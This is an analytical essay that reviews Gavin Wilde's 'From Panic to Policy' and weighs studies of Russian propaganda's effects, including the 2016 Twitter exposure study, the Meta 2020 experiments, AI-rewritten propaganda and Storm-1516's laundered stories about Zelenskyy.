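# Gavin Wilde's "From Panic to Policy" and the limits of foreign propaganda

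## What does the article argue?

In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), Gavin Wilde, a former US intelligence analyst, argues that Americans fear foreign propaganda more than the evidence of its effects warrants. He also argues that policy based on this fear can weaken the trust in democratic institutions that officials want to protect.

The Texas National Security Review, an American journal of security policy, published the article in March 2024. Wilde had spent much of his career working on the threat the article questions. As a senior analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, he helped produce the formal US assessments of Russia's influence campaigns of 2016 and 2020. In 2018 and 2019 he was director for Russia, Baltic and Caucasus affairs at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the White House. His CV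 on the website of the Latvian Institute of International Affairs, where he later became a senior researcher, lists election security and countering Russian influence among his duties at the council. When the article came out, he was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie's profile, *Gavin Wilde*, now lists him as a former fellow.

The intelligence agencies' January 2017 assessment concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered Russia's 2016 campaign and preferred Donald Trump. As Rolling Stone recounts in *He Confirmed Russia Meddled in 2016 to Help Trump*, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Putin was trying to help Trump win, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. The assessment did not estimate whether the campaign changed any votes. Wilde can therefore hold without contradiction that Russia interfered and that nobody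 has shown its propaganda moved voters. Michael van Landingham, the CIA analyst who wrote the assessment's first draft, also told Rolling Stone it was unclear to him whether such campaigns had changed anybody's mind. Neither man's doubts support the Trump administration's later effort, which PBS covered in *Ex-CIA analyst challenges Trump's attempt to discredit Russian election interference probe*, to portray the finding of interference as a conspiracy by the Obama White House.

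In March 2024, foreign propaganda was widely discussed in the United States. The 2016 election was still a raw memory, and another presidential election was due in November. The House had just passed a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell its video app, TikTok, or lose access to the American market, and the Biden administration was urging the Senate to pass it too.

### What counts as propaganda, and what Wilde concedes

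Wilde defines foreign propaganda as "deliberate and systematic attempts to use media to shape perceptions and direct behavior" in another country's politics. He adapts the wording from a textbook by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell. The definition depends on intent, so a true story can be propaganda, an openly state-run broadcaster can spread it, and a failed attempt still counts. Showing that a state produces propaganda therefore doesn't establish whether the propaganda works.

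Wilde concedes that Chinese and Russian intelligence services try to sway Americans covertly, and he thinks it reasonable for states to be wary of them. He accepts that media create authoritative voices and keep reshaping what a society regards as acceptable. He also cites historical research by the political scientist Dov Levin, which suggests that foreign powers can affect election results by covertly spreading scandal or disinformation about candidates, alongside threats, promises and campaign money. Wilde gives this last concession less weight than it deserves, moving on quickly to the point that such interference seems to succeed mainly where people already doubt their institutions and leaders.

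Wilde also doesn't think the threat should be dismissed. About a month after the article came out, he and three co-authors published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with a subtitle warning that both downplaying and exaggerating the risk help foreign propagandists, as Meduza noted in *How Russian disinformation really threatens the USA*.

### If scholars cannot explain influence, can spies use it?

Researchers have spent about a century studying media effects, the changes in what people know, believe or do that are caused by the media they consume. They still disagree about how strong these effects are and how they come about. Wilde does not try to settle the dispute, but argues from it that if researchers still poorly understand the relationship between people and their media, a foreign intelligence service probably understands it no better.

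Wilde supports this with recent findings, including a study that found no significant link between Russian tweets in 2016 and attitudes or voting. He also points out that US military propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had mixed success. One review criticised the programmes for copying the style of advertising and investing little in understanding the audience.

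The inference is weaker than it looks, because people often use what they cannot explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and a propagandist could also find a message that works by trying many. The narrower conclusion that does follow is that an adversary who wants a particular result from a particular audience has no reliable method to look up. The Afghan experience suggests that a large budget does not make up for the lack of one.

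### A century of the same worry

Wilde then argues that Americans have had similar fears about propaganda before. In the 1920s and 1930s, the journalist Walter Lippmann and several contemporaries, who had helped rally support for the First World War, tried to explain how persuasion works. Lippmann thought it unrealistic to expect the average citizen to be "omnicompetent", able to master every important issue and see beyond their own social circle. Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, went further and argued that government had a duty to interpret events for a dim or uninterested public, which he called the engineering of consent. The communications theorist Harold Lasswell wanted officials to protect democracy from authoritarianism by systematically manipulating their own citizens.

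According to the article, these men considered the public "volatile, unstable, rootless, alienated, and inherently susceptible to manipulation". The phrase comes from Jeffery Bineham's 1988 history of the period's media theory, not from Lippmann. They assumed that a message affects everyone who receives it powerfully and in much the same way, an idea scholars call direct effects. Critics later nicknamed this the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" model.

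The philosopher John Dewey disputed Lippmann's picture of the citizen. Lippmann thought individuals gained knowledge through isolated contact with the world, whereas Dewey thought it came from people dealing with one another. Dewey also believed that under the right conditions citizens could live free of outside coercion. Later, the sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that media have little direct influence and mostly reinforce the attitudes people already hold.

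This debate was still unsettled in the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy warned of communist subversion from within and national leaders told citizens that democracy depended on psychological vigilance, which meant telling healthy ideas from harmful ones. Donors such as the Ford Foundation directed money towards quantitative research that treated human behaviour rather like chemistry. Some theorists came to think of information as something like matter or energy, which a state could stockpile and direct at an opponent. Wilde sees the same idea behind today's talk of information warfare.

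Over the following decades scholars gave up on direct effects and described subtler ones. Local news about crime can illustrate the three that the article names:

- Agenda setting is influence over which subjects people attend to and discuss. After weeks of crime stories, residents regard crime as the city's main problem.
- Priming is influence over the standards people use when they judge. Residents now rate the mayor on crime and give less weight to schools.
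- Framing is influence over how people interpret a subject. A report that presents crime as a failure of policing makes a different remedy seem sensible from one that presents it as a result of poverty.

This history is strong evidence against the hypodermic needle model but much weaker evidence against media influence in general. Agenda setting, priming and framing are all media effects, and a foreign state could aim for any of them without converting anyone to a new belief.

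### What online data can and cannot show

Wilde argues that the idea of direct effects returned, after scholars had abandoned it, because of data. Social media platforms recorded what millions of people read, liked and shared, which revived the hope that someone could understand the public and then steer it. This hope assumes that new technology will reveal things about people that nobody could observe before, that automation will remove human error and bias, and that the resulting judgements will therefore be more accurate.

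The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that harvested data from millions of Facebook users and sold it to political campaigns, promising to infer voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. The scandal broke while Americans were still arguing about Russia's role in the 2016 election, and it made mass manipulation look like a solved technical problem. The article does not examine the firm's methods or results, but its general objections to the reasoning apply to the firm as much as to a foreign intelligence service.

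One objection, which Wilde takes from the economist Gary Smith, is that large databases are full of coincidences. If an analyst tests 10,000 online habits that have no real connection to voting, about 500 will still appear connected, because the usual test of statistical significance gives a false positive one time in twenty. With two groups of a million people each, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points will pass the same test, though it may be too small to matter. Even a real correlation between the pages a person likes and that person's temperament would not show that a tailored advertisement changes a vote.

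Wilde also objects that no one can point to a healthy information environment, free of lies and political warfare, to use as a baseline for the present. An economist can compare a crash with a working economy, and a doctor can compare a sick patient with a healthy one, but there is no community outside all media to serve as a control group. This objection is strong against sweeping claims that propaganda has corrupted a whole society. It is weaker against experiments, which create their own comparison by changing what some randomly chosen people see and leaving the rest alone. Wilde himself cites such experiments on Facebook and Instagram when they find no change in attitudes.

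Offline influences such as family, work, money and neighbourhood also shape political views, and platforms record only traces of them. People also use media to escape their lives or to express an identity they already have, so heavy sharing may reflect opinion without forming it. Wilde compares reading attitudes from social media data to working out the plot of a film by staring into the projector's beam.

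According to a passage in Scientific American, however, published research may underestimate these tools, because academics see only a fraction of the data and often rely on surveys that test one or two messages, while commercial firms spend millions testing thirty to forty thousand messages a day. That is a fair warning about what outsiders can know, but finding out which message draws more clicks does not show whether any of them changes a purchase or a vote. Wilde notes that the science is unsettled on whether online advertising sells anything.

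### Why people accept falsehoods anyway

Many people believe false things, and a sceptic about propaganda needs to explain why. Wilde draws his explanation from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Williams.

In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier (2021) argues that evolution has equipped people to be careful about what others tell them. If listeners were routinely worse off for believing what they heard, they would have evolved to stop listening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he explained that listeners first compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if the two clash. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome this. Advertising and propaganda usually offer neither, because the audience suspects the sender's motives and there is no time for a proper argument. Most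 people therefore respond according to what they thought before, and most mass persuasion fails.

Mercier's favourite hard case is Nazi Germany. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* he cites a study that compared cities where Hitler gave campaign speeches with similar cities where he did not, and found no difference in the Nazi vote. He says propaganda did not sway Germans who were not antisemitic, but made existing antisemites more likely to voice their hatred or act on it. On his account, propaganda did great harm by changing how people behaved, even though it did not change their minds.

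Mercier also admits a weakness in these defences. When several acquaintances tell people the same thing, they can fail to notice that it all came from one source, and so count one report as many. Propagandists exploit this through narrative laundering, in which they plant a false story and pass it through more credible-looking sources until real people repeat it.

Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that people can want to believe something because it comforts them or shows loyalty to a group, whether or not it is true. But they can't adopt a belief at will; they need reasons that seem to support it. When many people want the same belief, commentators and media outlets compete to supply those reasons in return for money, attention and status. Williams cites research in which partisans paid to avoid hearing the other side's arguments. He also cites a study in which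 people accepted a fact-checker's correction of a falsehood that favoured their party, but supported the party as much as before.

A Russian troll in this market sells what domestic producers already supply in bulk, which fits Wilde's view that the causes of the trouble are mostly at home. Supply still matters in this theory, because if people can hold a belief only when they can find a justification for it, whoever provides a better justification has some influence over what they believe. Williams says that right-wing media helped create the distrust of fact-checkers and universities that now protects false stories from correction. He also calls his article speculative and says that many of its claims need more empirical research.

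### Unproven, small or uncontrollable?

*From Panic to Policy* runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The article claims that the effects of propaganda are *unproven* when it calls direct causal links between propaganda and beliefs "speculative, at best". This is a claim about the state of research, and the scholarly disagreement and the trouble with online data support it well. But propaganda could still have large effects that nobody has managed to measure, and one good study could overturn the claim.

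Wilde claims that the effects of foreign propaganda are small when he writes that people are "far less impressionable than presumed". Gaps in the research cannot establish this. Establishing it requires studies precise enough to rule out effects large enough to matter, or a well-tested theory of why persuasion fails. Mercier offers such a theory, but Wilde cannot rely on it too heavily while also maintaining that the science is unsettled.

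Wilde argues that the effects of propaganda are beyond anyone's control, meaning that they are too unpredictable for any state to mould opinion "with any skill or reasonable expectation of success". This could be true even if the effects were sometimes enormous. He borrows from complexity science the idea that where outcomes depend heavily on initial conditions, the search for single causes is fruitless and effects are wildly unpredictable. But in such systems a tiny disturbance can have huge consequences, so the comparison supports the claim that the effects can't be controlled and weakens the claim that they are small.

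The differences between the three claims matter for policy. Unproven effects call for more research, and a government can largely ignore small ones. Large effects that nobody controls would still be dangerous, even though no foreign power could count on them. Wilde's advice to give foreign propaganda less attention depends mostly on the effects being small, which is the claim his four steps support least.

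## Does the evidence show that foreign propaganda has little effect?

Wilde's claim that the effects are small depends most on one study of the 2016 election, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around that election. The researchers followed 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed these users three times between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election whether and how they had voted.

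The participants also shared their account names, so the researchers could see which accounts each person followed. They collected about 1.2 billion posts that those accounts had made in the eight months before the vote and picked out the ones that Twitter later traced to the agency. Earlier work on the agency's influence had covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the agency's accounts.

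### Who had Russian posts in their feeds?

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts, but most of the posts appeared in very few feeds. One per cent of the participants, about fifteen people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates the usual exposure, because the typical participant's feed had no Russian posts in a given week.

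Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so any effort by the agency to win votes for Trump mostly reached people who already supported him.

### What the Twitter study can rule out

The researchers checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more over the campaign. They compared each person's answers in April and October, so fixed traits such as upbringing cannot account for the result. The questions covered eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, general ideology, and how far apart the two candidates seemed. People with more of these posts in their feeds did not shift more towards Trump's positions than others did, or come to see a wider gap between the candidates.

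A small or noisy study can also miss a real effect, so Eady and colleagues ran an equivalence test. This checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is at least as large as some chosen size, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no effect. Eady and colleagues used a size of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, that size would be 6 points. The data ruled out a relationship that large for 17 of 18 attitude measures.

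The 0.2 threshold is generous, though. Eady and colleagues cite field experiments in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could have had ten times that effect and still fallen below the threshold. The study's estimates were much closer to zero, typically around 0.05, so it gives no reason to believe the effect was that large, but it can't rule that out.

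For votes, the best estimate is that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his narrowest win, though Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. Suppose the true effect was at the top of the interval and every vote Trump gained came from Clinton, so that each one changed the margin by two votes. If the tweets affected nobody outside Twitter, the margin would have moved by roughly a third of a point. That would have been enough to flip Michigan but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three.

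These figures describe an association, and the researchers stress that they cannot confidently call it causal. People choose whom to follow, and the researchers could see which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read. I worry more about the concentration of exposure. The estimates depend heavily on a small group of committed Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Trump, and provide little evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted to the same number of posts.

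The study also covers only posts on Twitter. It leaves out images and videos, Facebook (where 126 million users could have seen the agency's material over two years) and the theft and release of Democratic emails. Some of the tweets also appeared in news stories. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) reports a search of 33 major American news outlets, 32 of which had embedded a tweet from the agency in at least one story. The Twitter study counts a person who saw the agency's tweets only in those stories as unexposed. But the search found just 116 such articles, a tiny share of what the outlets publish, so this gap in the measurement is probably small.

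### Do social media leave beliefs alone?

Wilde also cites experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 election. These experiments avoid the main weakness of the Twitter study because the researchers chose at random whose feed to change. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

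Wilde writes that shared content had "no discernable effect on people's beliefs or opinions". This closely follows the full title of the reshares paper but omits one of its findings. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political attitudes, but users who lost reshared posts clearly knew less about the news. People's knowledge is part of their beliefs, so the experiment did find an effect on beliefs.

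An experiment that ran alongside these had similar results. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid about a quarter of them to leave the platform for the six weeks before the vote. The rest left for one week. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on a test of recent news than those who left for one, a difference a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. They may also have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, supports the finding on news knowledge.

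Attitudes hardly changed. Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on issue polarisation and on trust in the election's legitimacy, a fifth of the limit in the Twitter study. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, by an amount equal to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

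This is better evidence for Wilde than the Twitter study. Participants who left Facebook lost everything on it, including candidates' ads, friends' opinions and any foreign propaganda. If losing all of that barely changes the average user's attitudes in five weeks, a foreign campaign that makes up a small part of the feed is unlikely to do more in the same time. But this argument applies only to average users and short periods.

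Newer evidence on false beliefs supports the same conclusion. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants repeatedly and used software to track their devices during the 2020 election and the Covid-19 pandemic. Heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significantly worse ability to tell true claims from false ones. But the study measured how much people used a platform, not what they saw there, and Li and colleagues warn that the few people who consume most of the falsehoods may differ from everyone else.

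### What critics of the experiments found

In another of the 2020 experiments, researchers replaced Facebook's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and found no change in attitudes. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit falsehoods about voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. The comparison group, which kept the ranked feed, therefore saw less misinformation than usual, and the findings may not apply to Facebook in normal times.

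According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes. This criticism mostly does not apply to the experiment in which people left the platform, because Meta restored their accounts the day after the election.

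All these experiments took away something people already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both introducing a ranked feed and removing it. In 2023, without the company's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative policy priorities, and their views of the war in Ukraine became 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to the Kremlin. The views of users who switched the other way did not change.

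Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off. A study that only switches a feed off can therefore find no effect even when the feed has already changed people's views. Facebook's users had been seeing its ranked feed for years before anyone ran experiments on it.

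The result shows that a feed can shift opinion on a subject Moscow cares about, and by an amount that the 0.2 limit in the Twitter study would not exclude. It doesn't show that Russian propaganda works. The algorithm promoted conservative content in general, and neither party allegiance nor hostility between the parties changed significantly. The result also comes from about 1,200 people who had opted out of X's default feed, so they may not be typical.

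Experiments on individuals also miss effects on a whole society. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and then both the treatment and control groups see the angrier material. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this problem for the ranking experiment, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are a poor way to establish what causes collective outcomes such as polarisation. Wilde objects to claims of large effects because there is no society outside all media to compare with, but this also weakens his own evidence for small effects. Nor can anyone repeat the 2020 experiments, because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since then, as Munger observes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*

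### Two findings that point the other way

Wilde acknowledges a study that reached the opposite conclusion about 2016. *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck et al., 2019) compared weekly changes in retweets of the agency's posts with the candidates' poll numbers. Changes in retweets consistently preceded corresponding changes in one candidate's polls by about a week.

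The fact that retweets rose before the polls did is weak evidence that they caused the rise. A good debate or a rival's scandal could make a candidate's supporters retweet more the same day and lift the polls a week later, once pollsters have finished their interviews. Retweets would then predict the polls without affecting them. The posts also went mainly to a small group of loyal Republicans, who could hardly have moved national polls by changing their minds.

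The historical research by Dov Levin that Wilde cites is good evidence that foreign interference can affect elections. But the effect it suggests on election results covers threats, promises and campaign money as well as propaganda, so we can't tell how much of it came from propaganda. A government that offers aid if its favourite wins, for example, gives voters a real reason to change their vote that a fake account doesn't.

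### Does AI change the picture?

Wilde mentions AI only briefly, to argue that constant vigilance would be futile against a flood of synthetic content. The best field evidence on AI-written propaganda comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They then began using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's comments, including a note that the article favoured Trump and showed Biden in a bad light.

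Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier peak, and the site covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible either way. AI made the propaganda easier to produce in bulk without measurably changing how persuasive it was. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from current models.

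More articles do not guarantee more readers, and the study did not measure how many people read the site. Volume might still matter, because people are more inclined to believe a claim they see repeated. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how a propagandist could exploit this by having AI reword one message for many accounts. This would work only if the same people saw the message repeatedly, and few Twitter users had that kind of exposure in 2016.

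The survey result is also weaker evidence of real-world effects than it seems. The participants had agreed to take part, read a whole article without distractions, and gave their opinion straight afterwards. Someone scrolling through a feed may only glance at the headline, or never see it. Suppose an article moves its readers by 10 points on a 100-point scale, one person in a hundred in the target audience reads it, and a third of that shift remains after a month. The average shift across the whole audience is then about 0.03 points. An article can therefore persuade survey participants and still have almost no effect on an election.

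### How far do the null results reach?

The Twitter study supports the conclusion that the agency's 2016 tweets, given how they were spread, did not greatly change the attitudes of the people who received them. Extending this conclusion to foreign propaganda in general requires another argument, and the best one comes from research on ordinary campaigns. American parties know their voters, speak their language and spend billions of dollars, yet field experiments usually find that their efforts barely change how people vote. To have a large effect, a foreign agency posting under false names would have to be more persuasive than these parties. It is therefore sensible to expect small effects by default from attempts to persuade voters through social media, though Eady and colleagues caution that foreign actors may adapt and that other political conditions may suit them better.

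Wilde is less convincing when he infers from scholars' uncertainty that adversaries are weak. Some of that uncertainty comes from limits that apply only to academics. The Russian agency was free to show its propaganda to random voters during an election, which academics can't ethically do. Meta could change its ranking 63 times without most outside researchers knowing the details.

A better reason to doubt the agency's skill is that it could easily have misread its own results. It could count likes and retweets but couldn't see votes. Enthusiastic Republicans would have supplied plenty of both, so a campaign that mostly reached people who already agreed with it would have looked like a success. This problem applies to any propagandist who has to judge a campaign by the audience's reactions, but much less to a state that could influence how a platform ranks posts. Such a state could change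 what millions of people see without first winning an audience, and none of the studies of fake accounts tested that.

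## Can propaganda succeed without changing minds?

The studies that found little effect mostly measured attitudes and votes. But a state might also gain from changing what people talk about, even if nobody changes their opinions. The best evidence for this comes from *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), a study of false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, Olena Zelenska. The stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that two of the researchers first identified in 2023. The stories sharply changed the conversation on X for about a week at a time. It is much less clear whether Russia gained anything from this.

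### How to launder a story

Narrative laundering takes its name from money laundering, in which criminals pass dirty cash through businesses until it looks like honest income. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, describe three stages, using the false claim that Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York:

- **Placement** is the first appearance of the story. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said she had served Zelenska as a Cartier intern, and who briefly showed a receipt. An Italian news site later found that she was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg.
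- **Layering** moves the story to sources that look more credible. Within days, news sites in Burkina Faso and Nigeria ran it, the Nigerian one among its sponsored content. More than three dozen Russian outlets then cited the Nigerian site as their source.
- **Integration** begins when real people repeat the story without knowing where it came from. X users shared this one in English more than 20,000 times.

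Outsiders can have trouble telling where layering ends and integration begins. In 2023, Linvill and Warren described the X account Lord Bebo as an influencer whom a fake account had spammed with the Cartier story. By 2025, in *Ukraine*, they believed that whoever ran Lord Bebo belonged to a Russian network.

Most campaigns never get as far as integration, Linvill told ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

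### Eleven stories, before and after

On 1 July 2024, the campaign released a story that Zelenska had bought a Bugatti sports car. Hardly anyone had mentioned Bugatti and the Zelenskyys together before, and the story is difficult to discuss without using the word "Bugatti". Warren and colleagues therefore measured what share of the X posts naming either of the couple also contained that word. They did this for the four weeks before the release, the week starting on the release date, and the four weeks after.

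They repeated the analysis for ten other invented luxury purchases between July 2023 and December 2024, comparing each story with the weeks before it, and then did the same with Google searches. To find out whether the stories added to talk of corruption or just replaced other accusations, they had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classify a random sample of 40,000 posts, with debunkings in a separate category.

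| Average across the 11 stories | Before release | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts about the couple that contain story keywords | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 1% |
| X posts about the couple that imply corruption | about 10% | about 17% | about 10% |
| Google searches about Zelenskyy that contain story keywords | about 0.1% | over 5% | about 2.5% |

X users wrote about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.5% of a typical week is roughly 39,000 posts. The effect faded quickly, but the campaign kept releasing new stories. Warren and colleagues estimate that over the whole 18 months, the share of posts alleging corruption was about 10% higher in relative terms than it would otherwise have been, which amounts to about one extra post in every hundred.

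The story is the only plausible reason that thousands of people suddenly wrote about Zelenskyy and Bugattis. Bots probably don't explain the increase, because the results held up when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers, and searches rose as well. But the keyword count includes people who mocked or debunked the story, and some searches may have come from people who doubted it.

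The corruption result is less reliable. When the model labelled a post as implying corruption, human coders agreed 87% of the time, but it missed 42% of the posts that the humans had labelled that way. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they would overstate the campaign's effect if the model recognised the campaign's stories more easily than other accusations. Such a bias seems plausible to me, since a post about a president's wife buying a supercar is easier to classify than a sarcastic reply.

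The timing of the stories is another problem. The Cartier story followed Zelenskyy's visit to the United Nations, and the Bugatti story, according to the German broadcaster DW, was set during a trip to Paris. Such trips may prompt complaints about corruption anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would count those complaints as effects of the campaign. With only 11 stories, a few such coincidences could distort the result.

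Warren and colleagues also suggest that if the campaign's other stories performed as well as those they studied, it influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. I doubt they did. The 2023 report gave minimum counts of English-language posts for 12 early stories. The two about luxury purchases had more than 20,000 (Cartier) and 40,000 (a pair of yachts), but six of the others had fewer than a thousand. The study seems to have measured the campaign's more successful stories. It also covers only one social platform, and Brookings' *Echoes across the airwaves* found that endorsements of pro-Kremlin narratives were rare on American political podcasts.

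### How indirect exposure hides an effect

Eady and colleagues compared people by how many of the Russian agency's posts appeared in their feeds. This comparison can underestimate a story's effect if the story also reaches people by other routes. Suppose a story lowers support for Ukraine by three points among people who see the original posts, and by two points among everyone else, who hear it from friends or politicians. Comparing the groups would show an effect of one point, even though support fell by at least two points in both.

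This gap means the Twitter study could have missed an effect, but it is not evidence of one. It is a smaller problem for the experiment in which people left Facebook, because they also stopped seeing their friends repeat stories there, though they could still hear the same stories on television.

Warren and colleagues also argue that propaganda may not need to change beliefs. They cite Twitter research that found legislators tend to follow the public's agenda, especially their own supporters'. A member of Congress who sees supporters posting about yachts might conclude that those supporters want to cut aid to Ukraine. Warren and colleagues measured the posts, but not what any politician concluded from them or did as a result.

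### Who started the yacht story?

The yacht story is the best test of this argument, because politicians did repeat it. In November 2023, a man calling himself Shahzad Nasir claimed on YouTube that the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir, associates of Zelenskyy, had secretly spent $75 million on two yachts for the president. The brokers told VERIFY, an American fact-checking service, that both yachts were still for sale. But the brothers' ties to Zelenskyy were real and had featured in the Pandora Papers, ICIJ's investigation of offshore wealth.

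Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, questioned whether the story was a Russian success, or even a Russian operation. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*, that he had searched X for "Zelensky yacht" in posts from before Russian operators began pushing the story, and found "a bunch of hits" within two minutes. If people were already saying this, Russia may only have joined in.

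In the interview, Rid did not identify the posts or give his cut-off date. Linvill and Warren trace the story from Nasir's video, the only one on his channel, to a site called The Islander on 21 November, a Senegalese site on 23 November and DC Weekly on 24 November. If Rid's search ended when DC Weekly published, he could have found posts that the campaign had prompted. Posts from before the video would be better evidence, but only if they described the same purchase. Even then, they might not be independent of Russia. A rumour that Zelenskyy owned a $35 million house in Florida was circulating by April 2022, and Nguyen (2022), in *No proof that Ukraine President Zelenskyy owns a $35 million home*, traced it to an apparently Russian-backed source.

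There can't have been many earlier posts. Warren said the share of posts about Zelenskyy containing the word "yacht" had been "basically zero" in the preceding weeks (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Rid may well have found a few people making similar claims, but that would not explain why tens of thousands of posts followed.

The case for Russian involvement is circumstantial but good. The yacht story followed the same route as the Cartier story, whose supposed witness lived in St Petersburg. DC Weekly had also shared an internet address with websites belonging to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia. It is harder to say which Russian organisation is behind a given story. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarises a 2026 Bloomberg investigation,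 lists a hoax about a Dubai apartment among Storm-1516's work. But leaked files described in RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* link the same hoax to the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor.

### From X to Congress

Rid is more convincing when he doubts that the yacht story achieved much. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to it on X and called aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war in our country's history". In December 2023, JD Vance, then a senator, asked on Steve Bannon's podcast whether America was going into debt "so that one of Zelenskyy's ministers can buy a bigger yacht". On the Media replayed the clip in *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists*. In 2026, Meduza reported that Vance had repeated a Storm-1516 story, relaying Bloomberg's account of this same yacht claim.

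A fabricated story had therefore reached a future vice-president within weeks. But Vance and Greene had opposed aid to Ukraine since 2022, so the yacht story gave them a vivid argument for a position they already held, as Williams's marketplace of rationalizations would predict. Thom Tillis, another Republican senator, ridiculed the story on the Senate floor, and Congress approved the aid in April 2024. The bill's months-long delay in the House may have helped Russia, but nobody has shown that the yacht story prolonged it.

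Some Republicans thought Russian propaganda was having a serious effect. Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said he heard Russian messages on the House floor (VOA, 2024). He was well placed to notice, but he also supported aid to Ukraine and had a reason to blame Russia for opposition to it. Support for Ukraine did fall among Republican voters. IGCC's *How Online Misinformation Paved the Way for America's Pivot Away from Ukraine* suggests that misinformation probably reinforced existing doubts, but it also notes that social media data cannot fully explain the change. Donald Trump's criticism of the aid is an obvious alternative explanation.

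Steven Lee Myers, a New York Times reporter who traced the story, told On the Media that reaching senators was "already a success". I think this standard is too low. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would celebrate such a share of the conversation, but its client would still want to know whether sales had risen. For Russia, the equivalent of higher sales is less support for Ukraine. Rid also warns that propaganda contractors exaggerate their impact to win funding, and a share of the conversation is a figure they could show a sponsor.

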